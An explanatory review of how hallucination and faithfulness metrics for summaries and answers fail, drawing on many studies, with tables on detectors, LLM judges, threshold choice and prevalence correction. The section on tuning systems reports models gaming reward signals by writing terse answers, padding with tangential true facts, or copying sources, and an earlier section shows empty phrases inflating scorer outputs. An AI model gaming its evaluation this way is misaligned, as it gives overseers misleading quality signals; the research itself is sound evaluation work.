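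Newer checkers have the same weakness. In *Verify with Caution*, Godbole and Jia (2025) tested GPT-4-turbo, GPT-3.5-turbo and three MiniCheck models on LLM-AggreFact, and grouped the claims by the share of their word pairs that also occur in the source. In summaries and long answers, the checkers caught only about half of the unsupported claims with the most copied wording. They also wrongly flagged more of the supported claims that were heavily paraphrased. The false sentence with "reject" shares 12 of its 14 word pairs with the article, and candidate B shares none, so these checkers would be least reliable on both.

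### A detector without its source

Removing the source is a direct way to test whether a detector uses it. Chundru and Biswas (2026), in *Domain-Specific Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, trained a DeBERTa model on HaluEval, the benchmark with hallucinations written by ChatGPT. They deleted the source from the test examples, leaving only the prompt and the response. The table gives the detector's F1.

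| Task | With the source | Without the source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Question answering | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Summaries | 0.96 | 0.73 |
| Dialogue | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| All three | 0.91 | 0.82 |

Chundru and Biswas conclude from the overall drop that the detector performs "genuine entailment reasoning". The summaries support this. Half of HaluEval's examples are hallucinated, so a detector that flagged every example would have an F1 of 0.67, and 0.73 is only slightly better.

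The detector hardly needed the source to reach an F1 of 0.97 on HaluEval's question-answering test. Chundru and Biswas suggest that ChatGPT's false answers contain implausible names and numbers. Length could be another clue, since HaluEval's false answers tend to be longer than the correct ones. The score is therefore weak evidence of how the detector would handle short, plausible mistakes.

The experiment may understate the problem, because the detector was trained with sources and then tested without them. A model trained only on responses might use the remaining clues better.

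### Harmless edits and empty phrases

Ramprasad and Wallace tested QuestEval, SummaC-Conv, UniEval, AlignScore, MiniCheck and GPT-4o-mini as an LLM judge. They first trained a small classifier to predict human labels from surface features, such as the word pairs and names that a summary shares with its source. They counted an example as easy if the classifier was confident and right, and as hard if it was confident and wrong. All six scorers had a lower AUROC on the hard examples, and QuestEval and SummaC-Conv dropped most sharply. Reliance on surface features may not explain the whole drop, because the hard group probably also has more mislabelled examples and subtle errors.

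Ramprasad and Wallace took summaries with known errors and compared how each summary's score changed after a human correction and after a GPT-4 rewording that should preserve the meaning. A good scorer should give the corrected summary a higher score and leave the score of the reworded one unchanged. SummaC-Conv and QuestEval scores barely changed after corrections. MiniCheck and UniEval often gave lower scores when the rewording introduced a harmless negation, such as "did not realize" for "mistakenly believed".

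For every scorer except QuestEval and the LLM judge, adding an irrelevant source sentence to a summary while leaving its error in place raised the score about as much as correcting the error did, or more. The judge also consistently rated the corrected summaries higher.

Ramprasad and Wallace then looked for wording typical of high-scoring summaries and found phrases such as "the document discusses". They appended either this fragment or a sentence asserting that the summary agreed with the document. The additions raised scores from SummaC-Conv, UniEval, AlignScore and MiniCheck by 0.1 to 0.15 on average, about as much as correcting a real error, but hardly changed the judge's scores.

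The table shows four published examples, which Ramprasad and Wallace picked for their large effects. The last column averages the two separate scores.

| Scorer | Subject of the claim | Claim alone | Phrase alone | Claim and phrase | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AlignScore | Release date of the PlayStation 4 | 0.33 | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| SummaC-Conv | Number of people in critical condition | 0.26 | 0.99 | 0.85 | 0.63 |
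| UniEval | Benefits of a text-encoding method | 0.48 | 0.99 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| MiniCheck | "Structural memory" in water | 0.005 | 0.98 | 0.49 | 0.49 |

In the last two rows, the combined score equals the average of the sentence scores, so the empty phrase raised the doubtful claim's score only through averaging. Using the lowest sentence score instead, or reading MiniCheck's verdict on each sentence, would prevent this. Averaging explains only part of the increase in the first two rows.

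Ramprasad and Wallace argue that the scorers should handle these artificial inputs, even if they are unlike their training data, because developers present such scorers as suitable for any source and summary. The phrases also aren't very unusual, since "the document discusses" came from real summaries.

These tests did not include FactKB. It processes the whole summary as one sequence, so averaging sentence scores cannot inflate its result. But like AlignScore, it is a RoBERTa model fine-tuned on labelled pairs, so empty phrases may still affect it. It could also have learned to treat copying as a sign of faithfulness, because the CNN/Daily Mail summaries in its training data, FactCollect, contain more copied text and are more often faithful than the XSum ones. These are good reasons to test FactKB, but they don't show how much an empty phrase would change its score, or in which direction.

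### Judges that use outside knowledge

The LLM judge was the most robust scorer in those tests, but in the experiment with altered articles it sometimes relied on its stored knowledge instead of the source. Ramprasad and Wallace write that GPT models "often default" to their own knowledge, which seems too strong for a judge that preferred the wrong summary in 3.1% of cases. They also chose claims from Wikipedia because the model was likely to have learned those facts already. A judge that checks summaries of private company documents has less relevant knowledge to use in place of the source.

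The problem appears to be worse when a judge grades short answers. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) replaced correct reference answers with ones that conflicted with the judges' prior knowledge, and the judges often failed to grade against the references they were given. This result may not extend to summaries or fact verification, according to the paper.

*Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026) is closer to source-based scoring. The researchers prepared 912 sets of facts, each in a true, a fictional and a counterfactual version, and had language models turn them into sentences. An LLM judge, Kimi, then rated the sentences for faithfulness from 1 to 5. Its average rating was only 0.05 lower for counterfactual facts than for true ones, and 0.03 lower for fictional ones. A second judge, DeepSeek, rated counterfactual sentences 0.18 lower, but the researchers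 consider Kimi more reliable. Some of the difference could reflect real errors, since the models that wrote the sentences may have made more mistakes with facts that contradicted their training data.

### One model grading another

Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022), in *On the Limitations of Reference-Free Evaluations of Generated Text*, make a more general argument. A text generator assigns a score to each possible output for a given source and tries to return the one with the highest score. A reference-free metric, M, also assigns a score to each pair of a source, x, and a candidate, y. It therefore has an ideal output:

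ideal output = the y that gives the highest M(x, y)

A source-based metric is in effect a generator, and evaluating a system with it means using one model to grade another. A reference-based metric differs because it also depends on the reference, which the system does not have.

Deutsch and colleagues conclude that developers can search for the output the metric scores highest while their system is running. They also conclude that the metric is biased towards systems that resemble its underlying model, and that it can give low scores to text that is better than its highest-scoring output, including text written by people.

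Deutsch and colleagues tested the argument on QuestEval and two translation metrics, Prism-src and COMET-QE. Prism-src scores a translation by its probability under a translation model, while COMET-QE was trained on human ratings. For German to English, the best COMET-QE score in a 2019 competition was 0.347. Choosing among one system's outputs by their COMET-QE scores raised this to 0.478. Yet outputs found by such searches often scored average or worse on reference-based metrics. These outputs had no human ratings.

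The output that Prism-src scores highest can be a bad translation. In one example, the source used the German word "Kater", which can mean a cat or a hangover. Prism-src gave −1.6 to a human translation saying that a man "only has quite a hangover", and −0.4 to its highest-scoring output, which said that he "has only one powerful cat". In a further test, the similarity of other systems' outputs to each metric's highest-scoring outputs closely predicted how that metric scored those systems, with average correlations between 0.88 and 0.95.

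A developer can generate 50 summaries of an article and keep the one that a classifier such as FactKB scores highest. The same selection is possible with any judge who works only from the source and the candidate, even a careful human editor. It does harm only if the scorer is wrong about the texts it rates highest, or if those texts are poor in ways it doesn't measure. For instance, FactKB should give a high score to a sentence copied from the article, which would be faithful even if it made a dull summary.

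The bias towards similar systems is harder to establish for FactKB. It cannot write summaries, and its scores are based on training with human labels instead of a summarizer's probabilities. COMET-QE, which was also trained on human judgments, seemed less biased towards machine output than the other two metrics. FactKB was trained on labelled summaries by older systems, so their style could affect its scores, but this is speculation.

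Nearly all the summarizers in the study had higher QuestEval scores than the human references. A low faithfulness score for a reference may be correct, because XSum's references often contain facts missing from the article. But it would be a fault if FactKB gave low scores to faithful paraphrases, as the checkers Godbole and Jia tested sometimes did.

Deutsch and colleagues accept that a reference has no obvious use in judging whether a summary is faithful. They advise using source-based scores to study how a system behaves rather than as a target to maximise.

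### Tuning a system on its score

Many developers train models to maximise these scores anyway, because a metric is an easy source of training feedback. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, trained language models to give long answers with fewer false claims. When the reward was the share of claims that were correct, the models learned to write short answers with little detail. An answer whose only claim is true scores 1, while an answer with 45 true claims out of 50 scores 0.9. They checked the claims by web search, so their work concerns factuality in the strict sense, but the same problem applies to faithfulness.

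Rewarding detail as well opened another loophole. Asked who Leon Wildes was, a model replied that Wildes was an immigration attorney and then listed many correct facts about immigration law. The final reward therefore has three parts:

reward = F / (T + 1) + λ log(1 + F) + μJ

F is the number of correct claims, T is the number of all claims, and λ and μ are weights. J is 1 if an LLM judge prefers the answer to one from the original model, and 0 otherwise. With this reward, hallucination rates fell by an average of 23.1 percentage points, and answers contained 23% more correct claims. Chen and colleagues adapted a claim checker for training and measured these results with its original version, so some of the gain may be specific to that checker.

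Ye and colleagues tried to get a better training signal by combining two imperfect metrics. For each article, they had a summarizer write two similar summaries and scored both with SummaC-Conv and SBERTScore, which compares sentence vectors. They kept a pair only if the same summary scored higher on both metrics, which removed 27% to 37% of the pairs. They then trained the summarizer with direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes a model more likely to produce the preferred text in each pair.

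The training did not use AlignScore, yet AlignScore results improved for all four models on both datasets, with BART's rising from 62 to 87 on XSum. Training on one metric was less reliable. Training GPT-J on SummaC-Conv alone lowered its AlignScore on XSum from 60 to 54, while training it on the pairs where both training metrics agreed raised the score to 71. These results are encouraging, but AlignScore and SummaC-Conv were both trained on entailment data and may share some mistakes. There were no human labels to check the gains.

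However, when GPT-4o-mini compared the overall quality of the tuned models' summaries with those from the same models before this tuning, it chose the tuned ones less than half the time in seven of eight comparisons. Its explanations mentioned the extra detail in the other summaries. Ye and colleagues consider some of that detail unnecessary, but leaving things out is also an easy way to avoid errors.

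A developer can also use a metric to choose among a model's outputs without changing the model. Soetedjo, Sakai and colleagues (2026) warn in *Enhancing Factuality through Consensus and Consistency in Summarization* that choosing with a single metric can overfit to that metric and inherit its bias. They combined FENICE, which checks each claim against the source, with MENLI, an entailment metric they used to measure how well a summary agrees with others from the same model. The table shows results on CNN/Daily Mail for one way of generating the candidates. FIZZ is a source-based scorer similar to FENICE, and the MENLI column compares the chosen summaries with human references.

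| How the summary was chosen | FIZZ | MENLI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary output | 39.4 | 4.5 |
| FENICE alone | 55.8 | 6.0 |
| FENICE and agreement combined | 52.4 | 10.4 |
| Agreement alone | 47.3 | 11.3 |

Each selection method did best on the metric most like itself. The combination came second on both metrics, but people preferred its summaries to those of the other systems, so the metrics alone could not have shown which method was best.

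The risk is greatest when a system and the detector that scores it are trained on the same data. Chundru and Biswas used DPO to reduce a small model's hallucination rate from 85.5% to 37.7%, as measured by their own detector. They acknowledge that both the model and the detector were trained on HaluEval. Since the detector could classify many responses without the source, the model may have partly learned to imitate the style of HaluEval's faithful answers.

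Models can also score highly with little effort by copying their sources. *Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026), which studies long answers written from retrieved documents, reports that models exploit faithfulness rewards this way, and that common defences "only move the hack". The scores are right in this case, because copied text is usually faithful, but readers who asked for an answer get a string of excerpts.

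### False sources and omissions

Even a perfect source-based scorer would pass a false statement copied from a false source. In the experiment with altered articles, a judge should have given a false summary of a false article the same score as a true summary of a true one. A judge that marks the false summary down has failed to measure faithfulness. Its low score might still be a useful warning that the summary is false, but an unreliable one, because it depends on the model's background knowledge. A user needs to check the source separately against other evidence to find out whether it is right.

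Most source-based scorers also ignore omissions. The hotel article fully supports "councillors voted on monday", which leaves out the result of the vote, and "councillors approved a four-star hotel at east cliff", which leaves out the demolition of three Victorian hotels. Both sentences should get a perfect score for faithfulness.

Some omissions are more serious because they leave a false impression. If an article reports that a drug helped mice but failed in patients, a summary could say only that the drug helped mice, and the article would support every word. QuestEval's score can fall when content is missing, but users can't tell from the score alone why it fell. Chen and colleagues point out that for open questions with no fixed source, it is difficult even to list the facts a complete answer should include.

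### Long documents and unfamiliar subjects

Long sources cause trouble because many scorers can process only part of the text at a time. Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein (2025), in *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization*, tested six scorers on science fiction stories, court judgments and collections of computer science papers. For each summary sentence, they retrieved the most similar sentences from the source, scored the summary sentence against each one, and kept the highest score. They then repeated this, adding the two sentences on either side of each retrieved sentence. The table shows the average scores for four of the scorers.

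| Scorer | Stories, single sentences | Stories, five sentences | Judgments, single sentences | Judgments, five sentences |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AlignScore | 0.10 | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.64 |
| MiniCheck | 0.11 | 0.19 | 0.47 | 0.60 |
| SummaC, simpler version | 0.11 | 0.14 | 0.36 | 0.39 |
| UniEval | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.84 |

AlignScore's average for the judgments rose from 0.36 to 0.64, even though the summaries were the same each time. The low scores for the stories are also suspicious, because expert writers wrote those summaries. A threshold of 0.5 would probably reject many faithful sentences.

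Mujahid and colleagues found that most scorers gave lower scores to general statements about a story or judgment than to specific ones. The evidence for a general statement is often spread over many passages, so no single passage fully supports it. For computer science papers, many scorers rated general statements higher, possibly because several papers repeated the same point. The researchers had no human labels, so they could not rule out that the general statements about stories and judgments contained more errors.

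To isolate the effect of splitting the source, Godbole and Jia ran a 7-billion-parameter MiniCheck model on whole documents and again on 500-token pieces. When splitting separated the words that a claim shared with its source, the model changed its verdict from supported to unsupported more than 10% of the time on eight of eleven datasets. Changes in the other direction stayed below 5%. Splitting therefore penalises summaries that combine distant parts of a document, which is often what a good summary should do.

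A scorer can be useless on an unfamiliar subject. FactKB made far more errors on scientific claims than on news, and the detector of Chundru and Biswas did even worse. On 106 biomedical claims from SciFact, it had an AUROC of 0.515, an accuracy of 34.9% and an F1 of 0.517. Flagging every claim would give the same accuracy and F1. A model pretrained on biomedical papers and fine-tuned on 484 SciFact examples reached an AUROC of 0.808.

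### Equally accurate checkers that disagree

A good average on a benchmark does not show how a checker will behave on a particular task. In tests by Godbole and Jia, GPT-4-turbo had an average balanced accuracy of 76.2% and the 7-billion-parameter MiniCheck model had 77.4%. Yet on five of the 14 datasets, they agreed on fewer than half of the claims that at least one of them flagged. A developer studying a system's errors would see a rather different set of problems depending on which checker they used.

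Checkers can also misjudge how often a system hallucinates. The detector in the earlier example flagged 25 of 100 summaries when only 20 contained a hallucination, so its estimated rate would be 25% instead of 20%. On a dataset of media interview summaries, GPT-4-turbo and a smaller MiniCheck model had the same balanced accuracy, but GPT-4-turbo underestimated the systems' room for improvement by 12.3 percentage points and the MiniCheck model overestimated it by 11.2.

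Rankings were somewhat more reliable. GPT-4-turbo was wrong on 26% of the pairs of systems and the larger MiniCheck model on 20%, but in these cases their scores either showed a significant difference where people found none or missed one that people found. When people found one system significantly better, no checker's scores significantly favored the other.

Godbole and Jia tried to correct the estimated hallucination rates by adjusting the larger MiniCheck model's threshold. They chose the threshold using human-labelled output from one system and applied it to five others. The table gives the average error in the estimated rates, in percentage points.

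| Type of text | Original threshold | Threshold chosen to match the true rate | Threshold chosen for balanced accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CNN/Daily Mail summaries | 3.9 | 1.9 | 14.8 |
| Recent news summaries | 3.0 | 2.3 | 10.2 |
| Answers to search questions | 14.4 | 3.4 | 20.2 |
| Text written from Yelp data | 15.4 | 6.0 | 19.3 |

Choosing the threshold that maximized balanced accuracy made every estimate of the hallucination rate worse. This is probably because balanced accuracy gives the rarer class as much weight as the common one, so the best threshold by that measure can flag far too many texts. A threshold that works well for finding individual hallucinations may therefore be a poor choice for estimating how common they are.

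## Reading the two kinds of score together

Papers often report overlap scores and source-based scores for the same texts, and sometimes one rises while the other falls. Haussmann (2025), in *The Challenge of Achieving Attributability in Multilingual Table-to-Text Generation*, tested a small language model that describes a table of survey figures in one sentence. One version wrote the sentence directly. The other, meant to keep the sentence close to the table, first wrote a plan of two or three questions with their answers, such as "6.8" for the number of children a group of Nigerian women would like to have.

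The results below are for English. STATA is a metric that Haussmann retrained on human labels for this dataset. The last column gives each metric's correlation with human judgments of whether a sentence was true to its table.

| Metric | Compared with | Without a plan | With a plan | Correlation with people |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BLEU | Reference | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.16 at most |
| chrF | Reference | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.16 |
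| FactKB | Table | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.22 |
| STATA | Table | 0.513 | 0.523 | 0.59 |

BERTScore's correlation was only 0.12, so Haussmann left it out of the comparison.

These results are consistent with each other. A table with dozens of figures supports many correct sentences, and the reference is only one of them. If the plan leads the model to describe a different row, BLEU falls even when the new sentence is correct. BLEU would also fall if the plan made the writing worse. That is possible here, because Haussmann noticed that plans made the models repeat themselves more.

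The evidence for better faithfulness is weak. A correlation of 0.22 means FactKB explains about 5% of the variation in the human labels. STATA explains about 35%, but its score rose by only 0.010. Haussmann considers this rise significant because STATA's scores span a narrow range, "from about 4.9 to 7.2". If that means 0.49 to 0.72, the rise covers about 4% of the range. Haussmann read some of the outputs and describes typical mistakes, but reports no significance test and had no human ratings of the new sentences.

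In a multilingual test of the same model, translated plans lowered chrF, BLEU and STATA. STATA fell from 0.552 to 0.542, as much as it had risen in English. The plans may have made the English sentences slightly more faithful, and the drop in BLEU is not evidence against that. Confirming it would require human labels for those sentences.

### Other studies that report FactKB beside overlap scores

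Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, used FactKB to test context-aware decoding, a way to make a model rely more on its source. The model calculates the probability of each possible next word twice, with and without the article, and then favours words that the article makes more likely:

new probability ∝ p(with article) × (p(with article) / p(without article))^α

Suppose "approved" and "rejected" each have a probability of 0.4 with the article. Without it, "approved" has a probability of 0.1 and "rejected" still has 0.4. With α = 0.5, the value Shi and colleagues used for summaries, "approved" becomes twice as likely as "rejected".

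ROUGE-L, FactKB and BERTScore precision against the article all rose for each of the eight models tested, on both CNN/Daily Mail and XSum. The table shows four of the models on XSum, with scores multiplied by 100.

| Model | ROUGE-L | FactKB | BERTScore precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-Neo 3B | 17.6 → 18.1 | 54.0 → 65.1 | 86.6 → 89.1 |
| OPT 30B | 17.4 → 19.5 | 38.2 → 45.6 | 86.1 → 89.3 |
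| LLaMA 30B | 18.7 → 22.0 | 47.7 → 66.4 | 87.1 → 90.3 |
| FLAN-T5 11B | 19.4 → 20.0 | 29.8 → 35.0 | 88.3 → 88.8 |

The change in decoding raised both kinds of score, but ROUGE-L was a poor indicator of which model was more faithful. Before the change, FLAN-T5 11B had the highest ROUGE-L of the eight models and the lowest FactKB score. It may have learned to add unsupported facts like those in XSum's references. Extra copying from the article could raise all three metrics, so their joint rise is weaker evidence of faithfulness than three independent improvements would be.

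Later papers on decoding have kept this set of metrics. *Dynamic Attention-Guided Context Decoding for Mitigating Context Faithfulness Hallucinations* (2025) reports improvements on 500 CNN/Daily Mail articles using ROUGE-L, FactKB and BERTScore. In *Context-Fidelity Boosting* (2026), Llama3-8B with one version of the method scored lower on XSum than the other two models in ROUGE-L (12.6 versus 14.6 for both) but higher in FactKB (67 versus 55 and 56).

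Wang and colleagues built summaries from the best-supported sentences in several drafts, and the two kinds of score diverged. In the table, the first figure is for the system's ordinary summaries and the second is for the rebuilt ones.

| System and dataset | ROUGE-L | BERTScore | FactKB | MiniCheck |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BART, CNN/Daily Mail | 30.68 → 26.23 | 88.22 → 87.23 | 98.47 → 99.46 | 94.96 → 97.73 |
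| Llama-3-8B, CNN/Daily Mail | 24.20 → 16.39 | 87.72 → 85.06 | 98.51 → 98.55 | 76.00 → 87.56 |
| PRIMERA, Multi-News | 22.17 → 19.56 | 86.89 → 84.49 | 94.36 → 97.54 | 63.06 → 85.38 |

Llama's FactKB score on CNN/Daily Mail barely changed because it was already close to 100. Its MiniCheck score on the same summaries rose by more than 11 points.

Wang and colleagues also asked people to compare 100 pairs of CNN/Daily Mail summaries. The judges preferred the rebuilt summary in 61 pairs and the ordinary one in 26, so the lower overlap scores did not mean worse summaries. Average ratings for consistency with the source rose from 4.03 to 4.47 out of 5, although relevance, clarity and conciseness improved more. Only one person judged each pair. The researchers acknowledge that choosing sentences by automatic factuality scores may inflate the gains on similar metrics, which makes the human ratings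 better evidence.

Their results also include the opposite pattern. On Multi-News, BRIO, a summarizer trained to favour outputs with high ROUGE scores, had a higher ROUGE-1 than PRIMERA (46.0 against 41.1) but a lower FactKB score (53.8 against 94.4). The other four source-based scorers also rated BRIO lower.

### Measuring semantic distortion

No published study seems to combine FactKB with BLEU, METEOR and BERTScore to measure semantic distortion. The closest is *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025), which examines how a text changes as language models repeatedly process one another's output. It tracks changes in wording with those three overlap metrics plus ROUGE-1 and chrF, and measures factuality with FActScore, using Claude 3.5 Sonnet to check each new version's claims against the original text.

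FactKB could replace FActScore in such a study if the original and the new version together fit within its 512-token limit. The original could then serve as both FactKB's source and BLEU's reference, so any disagreement between the metrics would come from how they compare texts. A fall in BLEU alone would suggest rewording, while a fall in both scores would suggest that the meaning had changed too. The size of a fall in FactKB's score does not show how serious the change is.

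### Four patterns and their possible causes

The table shows how to interpret the two scores for a single text. "High" and "low" are relative to thresholds chosen for each metric, since a raw BERTScore of 0.85 can be low while a BLEU of 0.50 is high.

| Overlap with reference | Source-based score | Likely cause | How a metric fault could produce it | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High | High | Faithful text, worded like the reference | The scorer misses a small but serious error | councillors approved a four-star hotel at east cliff |
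| High | Low | One changed fact in otherwise matching text | The scorer never received the part of the source that supports the text | Candidate A: councillors rejected a new hotel at east cliff |
| Low | High | A faithful paraphrase, or a choice of different facts | An empty phrase inflates the score of a false text | Candidate B: plans to replace three old hotels got the go-ahead |
| Low | Low | Invented or irrelevant content | The scorer marks down a paraphrase because it copies little | ministers scrapped plans for an airport |

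Candidates A and B belong in these rows only if the source-based scorer works. A scorer that misses the word "rejected" would move A to the first row, where it would look like a good summary, and one that relies on copied wording would move B to the last row, where it would look fabricated. Because the two scores can agree and still be wrong, a manual check should include some texts from every row.

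A faulty reference can also produce the second pattern, if the candidate repeats a detail that the reference includes but the article doesn't.

Average scores can hide a mixture of these patterns. If a system's BLEU score falls while its FactKB score rises, the system may be writing more paraphrases like B, but some of its sentences may still be like A.

### When hallucinations are rare

Suppose 5% of a system's texts contain hallucinations, and a detector is right 90% of the time on both hallucinated and faithful texts. Out of 1,000 texts, 50 contain hallucinations, and the detector flags 45 of them. It also flags 95 of the 950 faithful texts. In total it flags 140 texts (14%), and only 45 of those (32%) contain hallucinations.

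The same detector is much more or less trustworthy at other rates:

| Texts with hallucinations | Texts flagged | Flags that are correct |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 10.8% | 8% |
| 5% | 14% | 32% |
| 20% | 26% | 69% |
| 50% | 50% | 90% |

The detector is still useful at a 5% hallucination rate, because only 5 of the 860 texts it passes contain a hallucination. But someone has to review the flagged texts, and the 14% flag rate would badly overestimate how often the system hallucinates.

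If the detector's error rates are known, they can be used to recover the true rate. Sensitivity is another name for the detector's recall. Specificity is the share of faithful texts that it passes. The share of all texts flagged is then

flagged = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which dates from 1978:

true rate = (flagged + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

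For the example, this is (0.14 + 0.90 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.04 / 0.80, or 0.05.

Small errors in the estimated error rates can change the result substantially. If the specificity were 92% instead of 90%, the same 14% would imply a true rate of 7.3%. At 86%, it would imply zero. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that the formula also becomes unstable when the denominator is small, because a detector close to guessing provides little information about the true rate.

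Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, compare this correction with prediction-powered inference, or PPI. PPI takes the share of texts flagged and subtracts the detector's average overcount in a hand-labelled sample. A tuned version, PPI++, starts from the hand labels instead:

estimate = hallucination rate in sample + λ × (share flagged overall − share flagged in sample)

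The weight λ is larger when the detector tracks the human labels well. In the example, the best value is about 0.32. With that weight, if people find hallucinations in 4.5% of the sample, and the detector flags 13% of the sample but 14% of all texts, the estimated hallucination rate for all texts is 4.8%.

The next table applies Chen and colleagues' formulas to the same detector. It assumes 1,000 randomly chosen, hand-labelled texts and a much larger number of unlabelled ones. The figures are 95% margins of error in percentage points.

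| Method | True rate 5% | True rate 20% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hand labels alone | ±1.4 | ±2.5 |
| Rogan–Gladen | ±2.3 | ±2.3 |
| PPI | ±1.9 | ±1.9 |
| PPI++ | ±1.2 | ±1.7 |

When the true hallucination rate is 5%, the Rogan–Gladen correction is less precise than counting the hallucinations in the labelled sample. The correction makes more sense when the detector's error rates come from a much larger set of labels, provided those rates are the same on the new texts. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) warns that error rates from a convenience sample can distort the correction, and recommends sampling the validation texts in the same way as the texts used for the main estimate.

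Extremely rare errors need a different approach. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026) searches police crash reports for harm to pregnant women, which appears in about one report in a thousand. At that rate, even a specificity of 99% would produce about ten false alarms for every real case. The researchers therefore apply the correction only to reports selected by an earlier filter, 78% of which are real cases. A similar filter for summaries could select those containing names or numbers that aren't in the source, but it would miss other errors.

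*Catching One in Five* (2026) describes an LLM judge that found no defects in one set of conversations with AI agents. The paper concludes that, without independent human labels, this result does not limit how high the true defect rate could be.

### Why a combined score can mislead

An average of both kinds of metric depends on how many of each kind it includes. Suppose a developer averages BLEU, METEOR, ROUGE-L, rescaled BERTScore and a perfect source-based scorer that gives candidate A 0 and candidate B 1. With the scores from the earlier examples, A's average is 0.67 and B's is 0.28. A, the false sentence, scores higher because four of the five metrics compare the candidates with the reference.

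Evgin and colleagues gave equal weight to eleven metrics in their study of biomedical summaries for lay readers. To put the metrics on a common scale, they set the worst system's score on each one to 0 and the best system's to 1:

scaled score = (score − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

They reversed the scale for readability metrics, where lower is better. The scaling makes a system's score depend on which other systems are in the comparison. MobileLLM-Pro trained on abstracts wrote summaries at a US school grade level of 14.71. Among four systems with grades from 13.86 to 16.31, its scaled score was 0.65. After two systems with simpler wording joined the comparison, the lowest grade was 10.49 and the same summaries scored 0.28.

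As a result, MobileLLM-Pro's overall average fell from 0.784 to 0.595 even though its summaries had not changed, and its lead over a similarly trained Qwen model shrank from 0.058 to 0.006. A different set of competitors could reverse a lead that small.

The average can also hide the most important result. On eLife articles, Qwen trained on full text had the best scores on two of the three factual consistency metrics but came third of four overall. The overall ranking may suit someone who wants text that is easy to read, but it is a poor guide for someone mainly worried about false medical claims.

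*HalluScan* (2026) tries to prevent high scores from hiding low ones by multiplying its components:

HalluScore = (1 − factual error rate)^0.4 × coherence^0.3 × (1 − fabrication rate)^0.3

Multiplying the components gives a score of 0.50 to a response with no factual errors, perfect coherence and a fabrication rate of 90%, whereas averaging them with the same weights gives 0.73. Multiplication is an improvement, but the total still doesn't show which component was low. Coherence is also a questionable component because it measures how similar the response's sentences are to one another, so repeating one sentence would give a perfect score.

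### Choosing and validating metrics

A developer should begin with the task and the available texts. The choices below are starting points and still need testing on the developer's own data.

| Task and available texts | Metric for hallucination | Possible use of overlap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Summaries with a source but no reference | A source-based scorer that can process the whole source | Listing names and numbers missing from the source |
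| Summaries with a source and a reference | The same kind of scorer | Comparing content and wording with the reference |
| Short factual answers with a reference | An LLM judge told to accept true additions | A rough screen, since ROUGE penalises long answers |
| Descriptions of tables | A metric trained on labelled examples of the task | Comparing wording, if references exist |
| Translation with a reference | Human checks or an LLM judge given the original | Ranking systems, for instance with chrF |

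The next step is to label a random sample by hand. The instructions should specify whether a true statement that isn't in the source or reference counts as a hallucination. A second person should independently label some of the same texts, because a metric can't match labels that people disagree on.

Valjakka and colleagues show how misleading an unchecked metric can be. Their human annotator found hallucinations in 51% of 300 answers by Mistral-7B. The table gives the rate each automatic method would have reported and how many answers it labelled wrongly.

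| Method | Reported rate | Wrong labels |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ROUGE-L, tuned threshold | 28% | 93 |
| BERTScore, tuned threshold | 47% | 91 |
| GPT-5.4, flagging whatever the reference does not support | 99% | 144 |
| GPT-5.4, flagging only contradictions and false claims | 59% | 57 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, flagging whatever the reference does not support | 54% | 46 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, flagging only contradictions and false claims | 52% | 44 |

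BERTScore's estimated hallucination rate was close to the true rate only because its 40 false alarms nearly cancelled its 51 missed hallucinations. The two judges applied the first instruction very differently, so a developer can't assume that a strong model will use the intended definition.

The developer can then use part of the labelled sample to set the threshold and the rest to test it. Catching nearly every hallucination requires a threshold that flags more texts, which also produces more false alarms. For estimating the hallucination rate, it is better to choose a threshold at which false alarms and missed hallucinations roughly balance, or to use PPI++.

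If hallucinations are rare, a random sample of 200 texts may contain only about ten. Labelling extra flagged texts finds more with little effort, but the results then need weighting. In the earlier example, the detector flags 14% of texts, 32% of them correctly, and about 0.6% of the texts it passes contain hallucinations. The overall rate is 0.14 × 0.32 + 0.86 × 0.006, or about 5%. The estimate of missed hallucinations will remain rough unless people also label many of the texts that passed.

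To compare two systems, the developer should run both on the same inputs. Suppose both systems summarize the same 200 articles, and a detector flags 30 of the first system's summaries and 20 of the second's. If 18 articles led to a flag only for the first system and 8 only for the second, two equally good systems would differ by at least this much about 8% of the time by chance. If those counts were 12 and 2, with the same totals, the figure would be about 1%. The developer couldn't tell these two cases apart if each system had summarized different articles.

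The labelled sample should include output from both systems, because a detector's error may differ between them. With the first instruction in the table, GPT-5.4 overestimated the hallucination rate by 36 percentage points for Llama-3-8B's answers and by 48 for Mistral's. Part of any measured gap between those two systems would therefore come from GPT-5.4's error.

The final report should list each score separately, along with the text used for comparison, the metric version, the threshold and the score's agreement with human labels. *Agent-as-Judge for Factual Summarization of Long Narratives* (2025) follows part of this advice. It reports ROUGE and BERTScore as similarity measures, notes that neither was designed to capture factual accuracy, and bases its main factuality comparisons on other metrics.
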